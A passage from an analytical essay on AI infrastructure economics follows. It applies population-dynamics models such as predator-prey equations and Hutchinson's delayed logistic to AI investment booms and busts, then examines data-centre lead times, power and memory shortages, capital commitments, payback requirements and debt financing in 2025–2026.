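| Term | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| bz | Investment creates supply | b = 0.025 |
| dx | Supply decays, for example as products wear out | d = 0.05 |
| ry(1 − y/u₀) | Unmet demand recovers along an S-curve towards a ceiling u₀ | r = 0.01, u₀ = 100 |
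| α₁xy | Supply meets demand and so reduces it | α₁ = 0.005 |
| α₂xy | Met demand attracts new investment | α₂ = 0.005 |
| cz | Investment fades | c = 0.05 |

The equation for demand has the same form as the one for vegetation in the pasture model, with supply in place of the herd. The herd grows directly from what it eats, whereas sales first add to investment, which then adds to supply. This extra step acts like a delay, so swings that would otherwise always fade can go on for ever.

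Roman and Bertolotti set both α₁ and α₂ to a single value, α, the investment parameter. This simplification is fairly harmless because α₁ affects only the scale of supply and investment, while α₂ determines whether the market is stable. There are two thresholds at the baseline values.

The lower one, α₀ = cd/(bu₀) = 0.001, is the point at which supply can just replace itself. When demand is at its ceiling, one unit of supply attracts αu₀ of investment per unit of time. Supply lasts 1/d on average and investment lasts 1/c, and investment creates supply at the rate b. One unit of supply therefore leads to αu₀b/(cd) new units over its lifetime. If that is less than one, the product dies out and demand for it stays unmet.

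When α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level, but a higher α does not always mean more supply. Solving the equations shows that at α = 0.002 demand settles at 50 and supply at 2.5, while at α = 0.004 demand settles at 25 and supply at only about 1.9. As on a pasture, the sustainable level is highest when half of the resource is left. Once α is past that point, an industry that responds more strongly to sales ends up smaller.

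Above the upper threshold, which is 0.0051 to two digits, the market never settles. Investment builds up while demand is plentiful, and supply keeps growing for a while after demand has started to run out. Investment then dries up, supply decays, and demand slowly recovers until the next boom. This cycle repeats without any outside shock. The baseline value of 0.005 is just below the upper threshold.

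### Ten linked technologies

Roman and Bertolotti then connect several technologies into a network, typically ten of them with five links each. Every technology has its own three equations, and its ceiling uᵢ can now move:

duᵢ/dt = σ × Relu(Σyₖ − yᵢ)

The sum runs over the related technologies k. When demand for them is ahead of demand for technology i, the ceiling of i rises at a speed that depends on the diffusion rate σ. Better chips, for instance, raise the possible market for software. Relu turns any negative number into zero, so the ceiling never comes down.

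With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, average demand overshoots once and then settles. Raising σ to 0.005 with α unchanged produces irregular booms and busts, most of them larger than the one before.

The formulas for a single product suggest why faster diffusion destabilises the market even when investors are no more eager than before. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the ceiling, so if the ceiling rises from 100 to a little over 500, the upper threshold falls from 0.0051 to 0.001. A stable market can therefore start to cycle simply because its potential has grown. This is probably the most interesting implication for AI, since people usually take a growing potential market as a sign of safety for investors.

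The booms and busts are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice, with starting demand differing by 0.01. The gap between the runs grew at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time, doubling roughly every 700 units. Even someone who knew the equations exactly could not say far in advance when a bust would come.

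Chaos also begins at lower values of α and σ if a few technologies have most of the network's links, because a boom in one of them spreads to everything connected to it. Roman and Bertolotti infer that concentration on a few platforms makes busts more likely, and that open standards reduce this risk if they spread the links more evenly.

In their simulations, the chaos eventually ends with demand at zero, but the equations don't allow demand to reach zero. Demand shrinks only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can get extremely close to zero, and it starts to grow again once supply has decayed. A lasting zero must therefore come from rounding in the computer, or from a recovery so slow that the simulation stops before it. A reindeer herd is extinct once the equations put it below one animal, but a market can recover from almost no demand as long as people still have a use for the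 product.

The model's busts are closer to overshoot with oscillation than to overshoot with collapse, because nothing in the model erodes the ceiling, which keeps rising through the chaotic period.

### How much this says about AI

Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate the possible kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to any real industry. Nobody knows the value of α for AI, or even how long one unit of the model's time would be, so the thresholds of 0.001 and 0.005 can't be compared with actual AI spending. Roman and Bertolotti also say that the model can't predict when a downturn would come, and that a new AI winter is plausible rather than inevitable.

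The main comparison with real booms and busts uses 6.1 million transactions, from June 2017 to April 2021, in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are digital certificates of ownership for pictures and other collectibles. The number of transactions rises and falls in irregular spikes, as does demand in the chaotic version of the model. This resemblance is visual and was not tested statistically against other explanations, and many processes produce irregular spikes. The data also stop before the largest NFT boom, later in 2021, and the long slump that followed, which would have been a more interesting test of how the chaos ends.

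The assumption that supply uses up demand deserves the most scrutiny. Roman and Bertolotti compare demand to hunger, which disappears after a meal and then returns. The comparison suits collectibles, and it partly suits AI chips, since a company that has just filled a data centre doesn't need more immediately. It fits the use of AI less well. A programmer who gets a good answer from an AI today will probably ask it more tomorrow, so meeting demand can increase it. If that effect is strong enough, the main cause of busts in the mathematical model disappears.

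Investment in the model depends only on current sales, with no role for prices, debts or forecasts. Muth's objection to the hog cycle therefore applies in full. Investors who understood these equations would see that demand was running out and would stop before the bust, unless competition or uncertainty about the ceiling kept them investing.

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment together with more diffusion of knowledge between technologies, but their results only partly support more diffusion. In an earlier version of the model, which has diffusion but no supply or investment, technologies that grow slowly and share a lot end up further advanced than those that grow fast and share little. But in the full model, a higher diffusion rate is one of the two things that cause chaos. Their point about spreading links more evenly reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

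The version with diffusion alone is also the only one in which y can represent technical performance, and in that version y can stall but not decline. In the full model, the quantities that crash are supply, demand and investment. The model gives some support to the idea that AI spending could boom and bust, but it contains no mechanism by which people would lose the ability to build what they have already built.

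### What looking ahead can prevent

The value of foresight depends on what people can foresee. Suppose a market can use 1,000 units of computing capacity, 100 are in operation, and new capacity takes two years to arrive. Each year, builders order new capacity equal to half of what is in operation, until they believe the market is full. For simplicity, nothing wears out.

| What builders take into account | Peak capacity |
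|---|---|
| Capacity in operation, but no orders | 1,784 |
| Capacity in operation and all orders | 1,000 |
| Capacity in operation and all orders, but nobody knows how large the market is until capacity stands idle | 1,784 |
| Ten equal builders, each counting capacity in operation and only its own orders | 1,394 |

The first builders behave like Hutchinson's water fleas and overshoot the limit by 78%. If they count the orders already on their way, they don't overshoot at all. This is a strong reason not to apply the ecological equations directly to companies when the delay and the limit are both well known.

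If builders do not know the size of the market and expect growth to continue, the same careful counting achieves nothing. They could order less to be cautious, but they would lose sales if the market turned out to be larger. For the ten competitors, foresight removes about half of the excess. To do better, each would need to know the others' plans and be willing to leave customers to them.

Yearly investment can contract sharply even when investors have perfect foresight. In the second row, orders rise to 256 units in year 6, drop to 44 in year 7 and then stop, because the market will be full once those units arrive. If capacity wore out, orders would fall to the replacement level instead of to zero. The compute stock can thus rise smoothly to its limit without overshooting, while the capital expenditure that built it contracts.

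## How late AI builders learn that they have built too much

The last example assumed that new capacity takes two years to arrive, but for AI the lead time ranges from a few hours to about five years, depending on how much computing power a company wants. A company that rents a few hundred chips can stop renting when it no longer needs them. One that orders a building, the chips to fill it and a power plant may wait years to find out whether customers want the added capacity.

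### Lead times grow with scale

In September 2025 Edelman and Ho, two researchers writing for Epoch AI, estimated how long an AI developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| What the investment requires | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
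| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

An investment ten times larger takes about one year longer on average. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so Edelman and Ho assume that investors will probably prefer to grow in steps, for example tenfold each time, and look at the returns from one step before they pay for the next. As the steps take longer, investors wait longer for results and growth slows.

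Longer lead times could delay growth by years. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. With lengthening lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it to reach that value around 2035.

They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, and say a tenfold increase might add only four months. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. The estimate applies to a developer's whole stock of computing, so single training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved computing from other uses into training.

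### Power, memory and permits in 2026

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the data centre projects due in 2026 could miss their dates, according to the data company Sightline Climate. Five gigawatts (GW) of capacity were under construction, enough to power about five million American homes. Sightline found no sign of construction on up to 11 GW more, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

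Five months later, the energy research company Currence gave nearly the same figures, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*. Five months of building should have changed the numbers, so the two estimates may not be independent. Separate evidence comes from satellite images, which the analytics company SynMax used to identify likely delays of more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* adds that the companies deny falling behind.

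Electricity is the main obstacle. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 32 GW short of power through 2028. Many developers now plan to generate their own power. Sites that would rely wholly or partly on their own generators make up less than 10% of Currence's list but nearly half of the announced capacity.

Memory chips are also scarce. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use, to last until at least the end of 2027. The blogger Alderson writes in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects the shortage to ease when many new factories start production in 2028.

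Local opposition adds a political risk. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums on data centres in one month in early 2026. After the American midterm elections in November, the analytics company Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

Data centre additions still reached a record in 2025, and Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the reports of delays and moratoriums as accurate but incomplete.

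### Chips that wait for electricity

Amazon has been buying chips faster than it can switch them on. In 2026 it began taking ownership of some Nvidia server racks before their final site was ready, rather than on delivery there. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* describes internal emails, first obtained by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Some went into warehouses because the data centres did not have enough power. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast of when it could install them. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

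A shortage of power makes a surplus of working computing less likely in the short run, because chips without power cannot serve customers. But it also makes a surplus harder to notice. The hourly rent of a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, rose from $4.29 in January 2026 to $6.01 in October, according to Long Yue, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anyone who judged the market by that price would conclude that the world needed more chips, even though Amazon already owned chips it could not use. Those chips will come into service when the power arrives, even if rents have fallen by then.

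The effect is probably modest so far. Racks worth $3 billion a month are about a sixth of Amazon's planned $220 billion capital expenditure for 2026, and Amazon has not disclosed how many are in storage or for how long.

### The delayed logistic at AI's growth rate

Hutchinson's equation gives a rough idea of which delays matter for something that grows as fast as AI. Let N be the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and K the largest amount that customers could keep buying. With sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds, and K still far away,

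r = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 a year

The thresholds for rT were 1/e for overshoot and π/2 for lasting cycles. Dividing them by r gives the delays:

T = 0.37/0.92 ≈ 0.40 years, or about 5 months (overshoot begins)

T = 1.57/0.92 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months (lasting cycles begin)

Five months is very little time for a construction project. Epoch AI, which uses satellite images to estimate when data centres will open, allows 150 days just to get from a finished roof to a working building.

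If sales start at a tenth of the limit, as the herd did, the first peak depends on the delay as follows:

| Delay | rT | First peak, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 1.37 | 1.7 |
| 24 months | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| 36 months | 2.75 | 5.6 |

The peak rises steeply because sales multiply by 2.5 in one year, by about six in two years and by almost 16 in three.

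This calculation illustrates the mechanism. It is not a forecast, because several of its assumptions fail for AI:

- The limit stays fixed. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, partly because nobody knows the average size of the models behind it. But as long as a limit rises faster than capacity, capacity cannot overshoot it, however long the delay.
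- Current growth is unrestrained. Shortages of power and memory are already slowing it, so the true r may be higher. In 2023 quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold a year, and at that rate lasting cycles would begin at a delay of less than 11 months.
- Buyers respond only to past sales. Real companies can also count the orders on their way.
- Every purchase has the same delay. In practice chips can take months and factories years.
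- Nothing slows growth immediately. A lack of electricity does, which dampens the swings.

The result also depends on whether N measures computing power or spending. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so spending grows only about 1.9-fold a year, and the thresholds move to about 7 and 29 months. A two-year delay would then cause lasting cycles in computing power but fading ones in spending, which cannot both be right for the same chips. The safer conclusion is only that lead times of one to three years are long for an industry whose computing power more than doubles every year.

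### Waiting for results or ordering ahead

Edelman and Ho conclude that long lead times will slow growth. In Hutchinson's equation, long delays make a population overshoot. The conclusions differ because Edelman and Ho's investors stop and wait for results, while Hutchinson's animals keep breeding.

Suppose a market can use 10 units of computing capacity, but nobody knows this until some capacity stands idle. A builder starts with one unit and always orders enough to double the total that it has built or ordered. It can wait until each order is in use before it places the next, or it can place an order every year regardless:

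| Lead time | Waits for each order | Orders every year | Orders every year and can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 units in year 4 | 16 units in year 4 | 16 units in year 4 |
| 2 years | 16 units in year 8 | 32 units in year 6 | 16 units in year 5 |
| 3 years | 16 units in year 12 | 64 units in year 8 | 16 units in year 6 |

Each cell gives the peak and when it occurs. For the builder who waits, a longer lead time delays the peak without raising it, which is the slowdown that Edelman and Ho predict. For the builder who orders every year, each extra year of lead time doubles the peak, because one more order is already on the way when the surplus appears. The right to cancel undelivered orders brings the peak back to 16.

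Even the careful builder passes the limit by 60%, because its last step is too large. This is a weakness of growing tenfold at a time. If the limit is just above current capacity, the next step exceeds it almost tenfold. Real steps are usually smaller, because companies build large sites one building at a time and can stop between buildings.

### Projects that companies can still drop

Developers have not yet firmly committed to most of the capacity they have announced. Currence counted about 190 GW announced since 2024, far more than developers are building. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that hundreds of recent projects have not reached construction. Stephen Lezak, who co-wrote the white paper behind Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), calls much of this capacity "bragawatts". A developer loses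 little by giving up a site it has only announced.

Some developers have halted projects. OpenAI, a leading developer, paused its large Stargate data centre in the United Kingdom, but it cited energy costs rather than a lack of customers (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). Cancellations were still rare in February 2026, when Sightline's database listed nine.

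Companies may also be able to cut spending on chips before spending on buildings. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026 went on short-lived assets such as processors. If chips take only about six months to buy, most of this money stays uncommitted until fairly late. A company could finish a building but leave part of it empty, so its capital expenditure would fall quickly while construction continued.

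### What companies have already promised to buy

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had been a year earlier.

The total consists of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started yet and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some leases last 30 years, so their annual cost is much smaller than the headline figure. Some of the orders are unrelated to data centres. Still, $1.9 trillion is about two years of the industry's capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. If most of these orders are binding, the companies could keep receiving equipment long after discovering a surplus.

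How binding these commitments are depends on the contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. A long lease has a similar effect, since the tenant owes rent on an empty building. A company that has to pay for space and power anyway saves less by leaving them unused, though neither contract forces it to install chips. The commitment may also fall on a different company from the one using the chips. An AI developer that rents its computing on short terms can leave quickly, while the cloud company is still committed to the data centre it built for that developer.

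Chip orders now also reach much further ahead than the six months in Edelman and Ho's table. Amazon plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of an earlier commitment to more than one million, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*.

### Why it is hard to wait

In a shortage, a company that waits may not be able to get what it needs later. According to Long Yue, Amazon took its racks early because competitors would otherwise have bought them. Waiting can also put Amazon's power supply at risk, because some grid agreements have "use it or lose it" clauses under which a project that misses a milestone can lose the electricity reserved for it. Amazon tracks this risk on a dashboard.

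Sightline found that companies that reserved power and equipment early were bringing capacity online quickly while others waited. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in August 2026 that customers secure land, power and buildings two to three years ahead.

Scarcity weakens Edelman and Ho's argument just when lead times are longest. Longer queues give each company a reason to order sooner, and perhaps to order more than it expects to need, which lengthens the queues further. Some of that demand would vanish if supply became plentiful, because companies would no longer need to order as a precaution.

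Growth in 2026 also fits the view that builders commit early better than the view that they wait. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that spending on computing was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, compared with the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho had started from. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

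Across the industry, growth in chip sales may have slowed slightly since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. One year is also a short test of a forecast that runs to 2035, since companies chose many of the sites that opened in 2026 before lead times became so long. So far, though, the leading developers show little sign of pausing to see how their last investment turned out.

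### Late news of a shortage

When lead times are long, a company also learns late that it has built too little. Long Yue reports that in 2023 the executive in charge of Amazon's AI infrastructure promised the company's chief executive that the cloud business would no longer be short of capacity by 2027. Amazon now expects demand to still exceed its capacity in 2027. It has 44 GW under development in the United States, more than three times the 13.9 GW it operates.

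Amazon's shortage is evidence against the idea that AI builders always build too much. But the hog cycle also begins with a shortage, so the shortage alone doesn't show whether Amazon's plans will turn out to be the right size. Some physical delays were outside the company's control, so part of the shortage reflects a lack of power rather than too few orders.

The same problem affects suppliers further from the final customer. The Oxford white paper finds that markets for copper, transformers and electrical steel are responding to the data centres developers announce rather than the ones they deliver, which risks high prices in the short run and oversupply later. A transformer maker that expands to supply 190 GW of announced data centres could have too much capacity even if every finished data centre is full.

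Chip factories have the longest lead times, but their owners have doubted some forecasts. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip manufacturers and investors reacted with disbelief. The manufacturers' caution protects the companies they supply, because those companies can't fill data centres with chips that were never made. It may limit an overshoot in computing more effectively than their customers' caution. The protection is weaker for memory, where factories due in 2028 will add supply even if the shortage that prompted them has ended.

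## Whether revenue and credit can support the spending

Long lead times cause an overshoot only if companies are building more than customers will eventually pay for. Revenue limits how much AI spending can be sustained, although lenders can let companies exceed that limit for a few years by covering the difference.

### What a year's purchases have to earn

Suppose a company spends C on equipment that lasts n years, using money on which investors want a yearly return i. To repay them in equal instalments, the equipment has to earn this much each year after running costs:

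A = C × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Banks use the same formula for mortgage payments. It follows from requiring that the n yearly instalments, each divided by (1 + i) once for each year until it is paid, add up to C. If a share m of revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and research, the company needs yearly revenue of R = A/m to cover the instalment A.

The Software Strategies Blog puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $750–830 billion, so $800 billion is a reasonable round number. If all five divide their spending as Microsoft does, three quarters of it, or $600 billion, goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, and $200 billion on buildings and power supply, which might last 20 years. Suppose also that half of revenue is left after running costs, and that investors want 12%, the return that the research company Gartner (2026)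 uses in its own estimate. The revenue needed to pay for 2026 alone then depends on how long the chips last:

| Chip life | Yearly capital cost | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $277 billion | $553 billion |
| 4 years | $224 billion | $449 billion |
| 5 years | $193 billion | $386 billion |
| 6 years | $173 billion | $345 billion |
| 8 years | $148 billion | $295 billion |

The return investors want affects the revenue needed less than chip life does. With five-year chips, lowering that return from 12% to 8% reduces the revenue needed from $386 billion to $341 billion. With the return still at 12%, keeping 70% of revenue instead of half reduces the revenue needed to $276 billion.

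A chip's useful life ends when its rental income no longer covers its electricity and upkeep, even if it still works. Recent evidence suggests that chips have long useful lives. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30–50% in one quarter at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. According to the television presenter Jim Cramer, CoreWeave's chief executive expects chips he bought four years ago to earn more in 2027 than in any year so far.

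But those prices reflect a shortage. If chips became plentiful, customers would prefer newer ones that do more with the same electricity, and older chips would become unprofitable sooner. Companies would then have fewer years to recover the cost of their chips, so they would need more revenue each year just as rents were falling.

### Revenue through 2030

Companies buy equipment every year, so the revenue they need keeps rising even if their spending doesn't. With five-year chips, spending of $800 billion a year from 2026 requires $386 billion of revenue in the first year, twice that in the second and $1.9 trillion in 2030. The table adds up the five years, with a more favourable set of assumptions for comparison:

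| Yearly spending, 2026–2030 | Five-year chips, half of revenue left | Eight-year chips, 70% of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $800 billion | $5.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Rises 60% in 2027, then stays there | $8.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

Gartner estimates that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. But it forecasts that businesses and consumers will pay at most $3.6 trillion for AI from data centres over that period (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

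Only one of the four totals in the table is below $3.6 trillion. Revenue of $3.6 trillion could repay steady spending of about $500 billion a year on the stricter assumptions and about $910 billion on the favourable ones. This range is a rough estimate of the carrying capacity. Spending of $800 billion in 2026 is within the range, but a 60% rise in 2027 would take it to about $1.3 trillion, well above the upper end.

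Gartner's $8.5 trillion figure would be too strict if it charged the full price of a chip bought in 2029 to revenue before 2031, since the chip will still bring in revenue after that. The table leaves out costs that fall due after 2030, and one of its rising paths still comes to $8.1 trillion. Comparing spending directly with revenue is less informative, because any fast-growing industry spends ahead of its revenue, including those that turn out well. The bank Citi, for example, expects $8.9 trillion of AI capital expenditure and $3.3 trillion of AI revenue between 2026 and 2030, according to the Software Strategies Blog.

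The consultancy Bain is stricter than either. Cooter reports Bain's estimate that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which would take more than $6 trillion in yearly revenue to support. If chips last five years, paying for five years of spending at that level would take about $3.6 trillion in yearly revenue if half of it were left after running costs, and $6 trillion if 30% were left. So Bain's estimate is plausible if AI developers have to keep spending heavily on research and staff.

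Revenue forecasts are the weakest part of all these comparisons. Citi raised its forecast from $2.8 trillion to $3.3 trillion in a single revision in March 2026. Definitions also differ a lot. Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on rented AI infrastructure at $42 billion for 2026, rising to $66 billion in 2027. CoreWeave alone expects revenue of about $13 billion for 2026, so the $42 billion probably covers only a narrow part of the market, and comparing it with $800 billion of capital expenditure would be misleading.

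Revenue from AI products also excludes some of the money companies make using AI chips. Meta, for example, uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and reports the resulting income as advertising revenue.

### What the largest companies can borrow

The companies that buy most of the chips have large profits from other businesses. According to the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, they seem to have paid for much of the first $500–600 billion of AI investment out of retained earnings. They later turned to borrowing. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai) puts bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $100 billion by the end of 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years.

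Total bond sales more than doubled in 2026. Matt Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, lists sales of about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. Microsoft sold no bonds. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the largest companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) to fall to a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Stanciuc reported that free cash flow was already negative at both Alphabet and Meta in autumn 2026.

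Brill finds the borrowing less alarming than it looks. Since the end of 2024, these companies have added $365 billion of debt, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. But that measure of earnings excludes the cost of chips wearing out, which a company that buys hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips can't ignore.

The payback formula is a fairer test. It puts the cost of everything the five companies bought in 2025 and 2026 at about $290 billion a year, assuming a 12% rate and chips that last five years. The $323 billion of extra earnings covers that, although part of the increase comes from advertising and shopping growth that would have happened without AI. If spending rose by 60% in 2027, that year's purchases would add $309 billion a year. Brill cites projections that earnings will grow 30% a year, but that would cover the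 added cost only if earnings already exceed about $1 trillion.

The largest companies can probably afford what they have bought so far, even if AI revenue alone wouldn't pay for it. As long as shareholders let them spend other profits on chips, the carrying capacity for their spending is higher than the estimate based on AI revenue.

### How willing lenders are

*AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in late October that American companies had broken the pandemic-era record for bond sales. The US Federal Reserve estimates that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such debt makes up about 31% of bonds from highly rated companies outside finance,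 up from under 6%.

A later market estimate for 2026 is lower, at $599 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the two totals use different definitions and include different private deals. The lower figure therefore does not mean that borrowing fell during the autumn.

Lenders still charge highly rated companies only slightly more interest than the US government pays. Brill puts this difference, called the spread, at just under 0.8 percentage points. The spread has widened for Oracle, a weaker borrower, and the BIS, an organisation of central banks, found in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* that the cost of insuring against default rose most for the large companies with lower credit ratings. Brill says that lenders now want faster repayment and prefer finished data centres to ones still being built. His company may own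 the debt he writes about, and he expects to buy more of it as it gets cheaper.

Large technology companies leave much of the borrowing to other companies. In a common arrangement that the BIS describes, a separate company borrows the money and builds the data centre, while a large technology company owns a minority stake in that company and signs a long lease. The debt doesn't appear on the technology company's balance sheet, but the company still owes the rent if demand falls short. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of such leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, on top of debt that it expects to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. It notes that the $3 trillion is not directly comparable with debt. The figure is undiscounted, so a payment due in ten years counts as much as one due now.

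High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the construction debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. The Federal Reserve asked 23 market participants in September and October which risks to the financial system stood out, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. The survey measures concern, not losses, but worried lenders can reduce the carrying capacity by lending less, even while all the data centres are still in use.

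### Customers who can't get enough

Companies that rent out AI chips have more customers than they can serve. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company is "largely sold out through 2027", and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 168% higher than a year earlier. Oracle kept its GPUs in use 97.9% of the time and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices.

AI developers' revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, almost 15 times that of a year earlier. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that consumer spending on AI has more than tripled in a year, to $40 billion.

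Epoch AI's finding that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for capacity, points the same way, but it concerns growth more than present levels. Epoch AI estimated how much text one leading open-weight model could produce on Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025:

| Tokens that the model reads for each 1,000 it writes | Possible output per second |
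|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens |

To estimate demand, Epoch AI supposed that all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta. Together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could have met that demand for short requests, but possibly not for AI agents, which often read a lot before writing anything. If capacity is five times demand and both keep growing at these rates, demand will catch up in about 18 months.

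Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Google's count includes the summaries it shows to people who search for free. If token use grows tenfold while the average price per token falls by 80%, revenue only doubles.

The research company TrendForce expects the capital expenditure of nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. This is a forecast of spending, not demand, and part of the increase comes from higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion while shipments grow by only about 36%, which works out to roughly 41% more money per server. Some of this pays for more powerful machines, and some for scarce memory, which raises the revenue needed to support the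 spending without adding any computing.

### A shortage now and a glut later

MacCarthy accepts that data centres are scarce but calls the shortage temporary. He expects the industry to build more than customers can pay for, as railway and internet cable companies did, and then to contract sharply enough to harm the wider economy.

The two claims are compatible because the shortage is in present capacity, while much of the spending is for capacity that won't arrive for a year or more. Still, MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the shortage will get worse, with worldwide demand of 56 gigawatts against 51 gigawatts of new facilities in 2027, and 86 against 68 in 2028. If that is right, a general glut before 2029 is unlikely. But the 2028 gap would vanish if demand turned out 21% lower than forecast, which is a modest error for a market growing this fast.

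Demand for computing could fall sharply without customers losing interest in AI, because investors pay for some of it. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion from its customers and spends $40 billion on computing and $10 billion on staff. Investors supply the missing $20 billion. If they stop and the developer keeps its staff, it can afford only $20 billion of computing, half as much as before, even if its customers spend the same amount.

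Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the coming decade, or more than $600 billion including chip deals, according to the share-sale documents MacCarthy cites. That is about $60 billion a year, while its revenue in early 2026 was running at about $33 billion a year. If revenue doubled again, it would cover the computing but not the company's other costs. Revenue rose 15-fold in a year, so another doubling looks quite achievable, and Anthropic's demand for computing may soon depend much less on investors.

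Suppliers also finance some of their customers. In 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, which buys its chips. Fan Zhijing, who summarised the Federal Reserve's report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, notes that chip makers also guarantee the resale value of GPUs that smaller companies use as security for loans. If AI chips lost value, these chip makers would lose sales and have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time.

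The shortage doesn't protect all companies equally. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a specialist company that mainly rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them. It still made a loss in its record quarter, and by mid-November its shares had fallen 23% since the start of the year, while Oracle's had fallen 34%. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Scott (2026) reported in *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030* that shares in CoreWeave and three similar companies fell by double-digit percentages after Gartner published the forecast. A neocloud can fail because its debts are too expensive, even when all its chips are in use. A stronger company would then probably buy the chips and keep them running.

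### Slower growth or contraction

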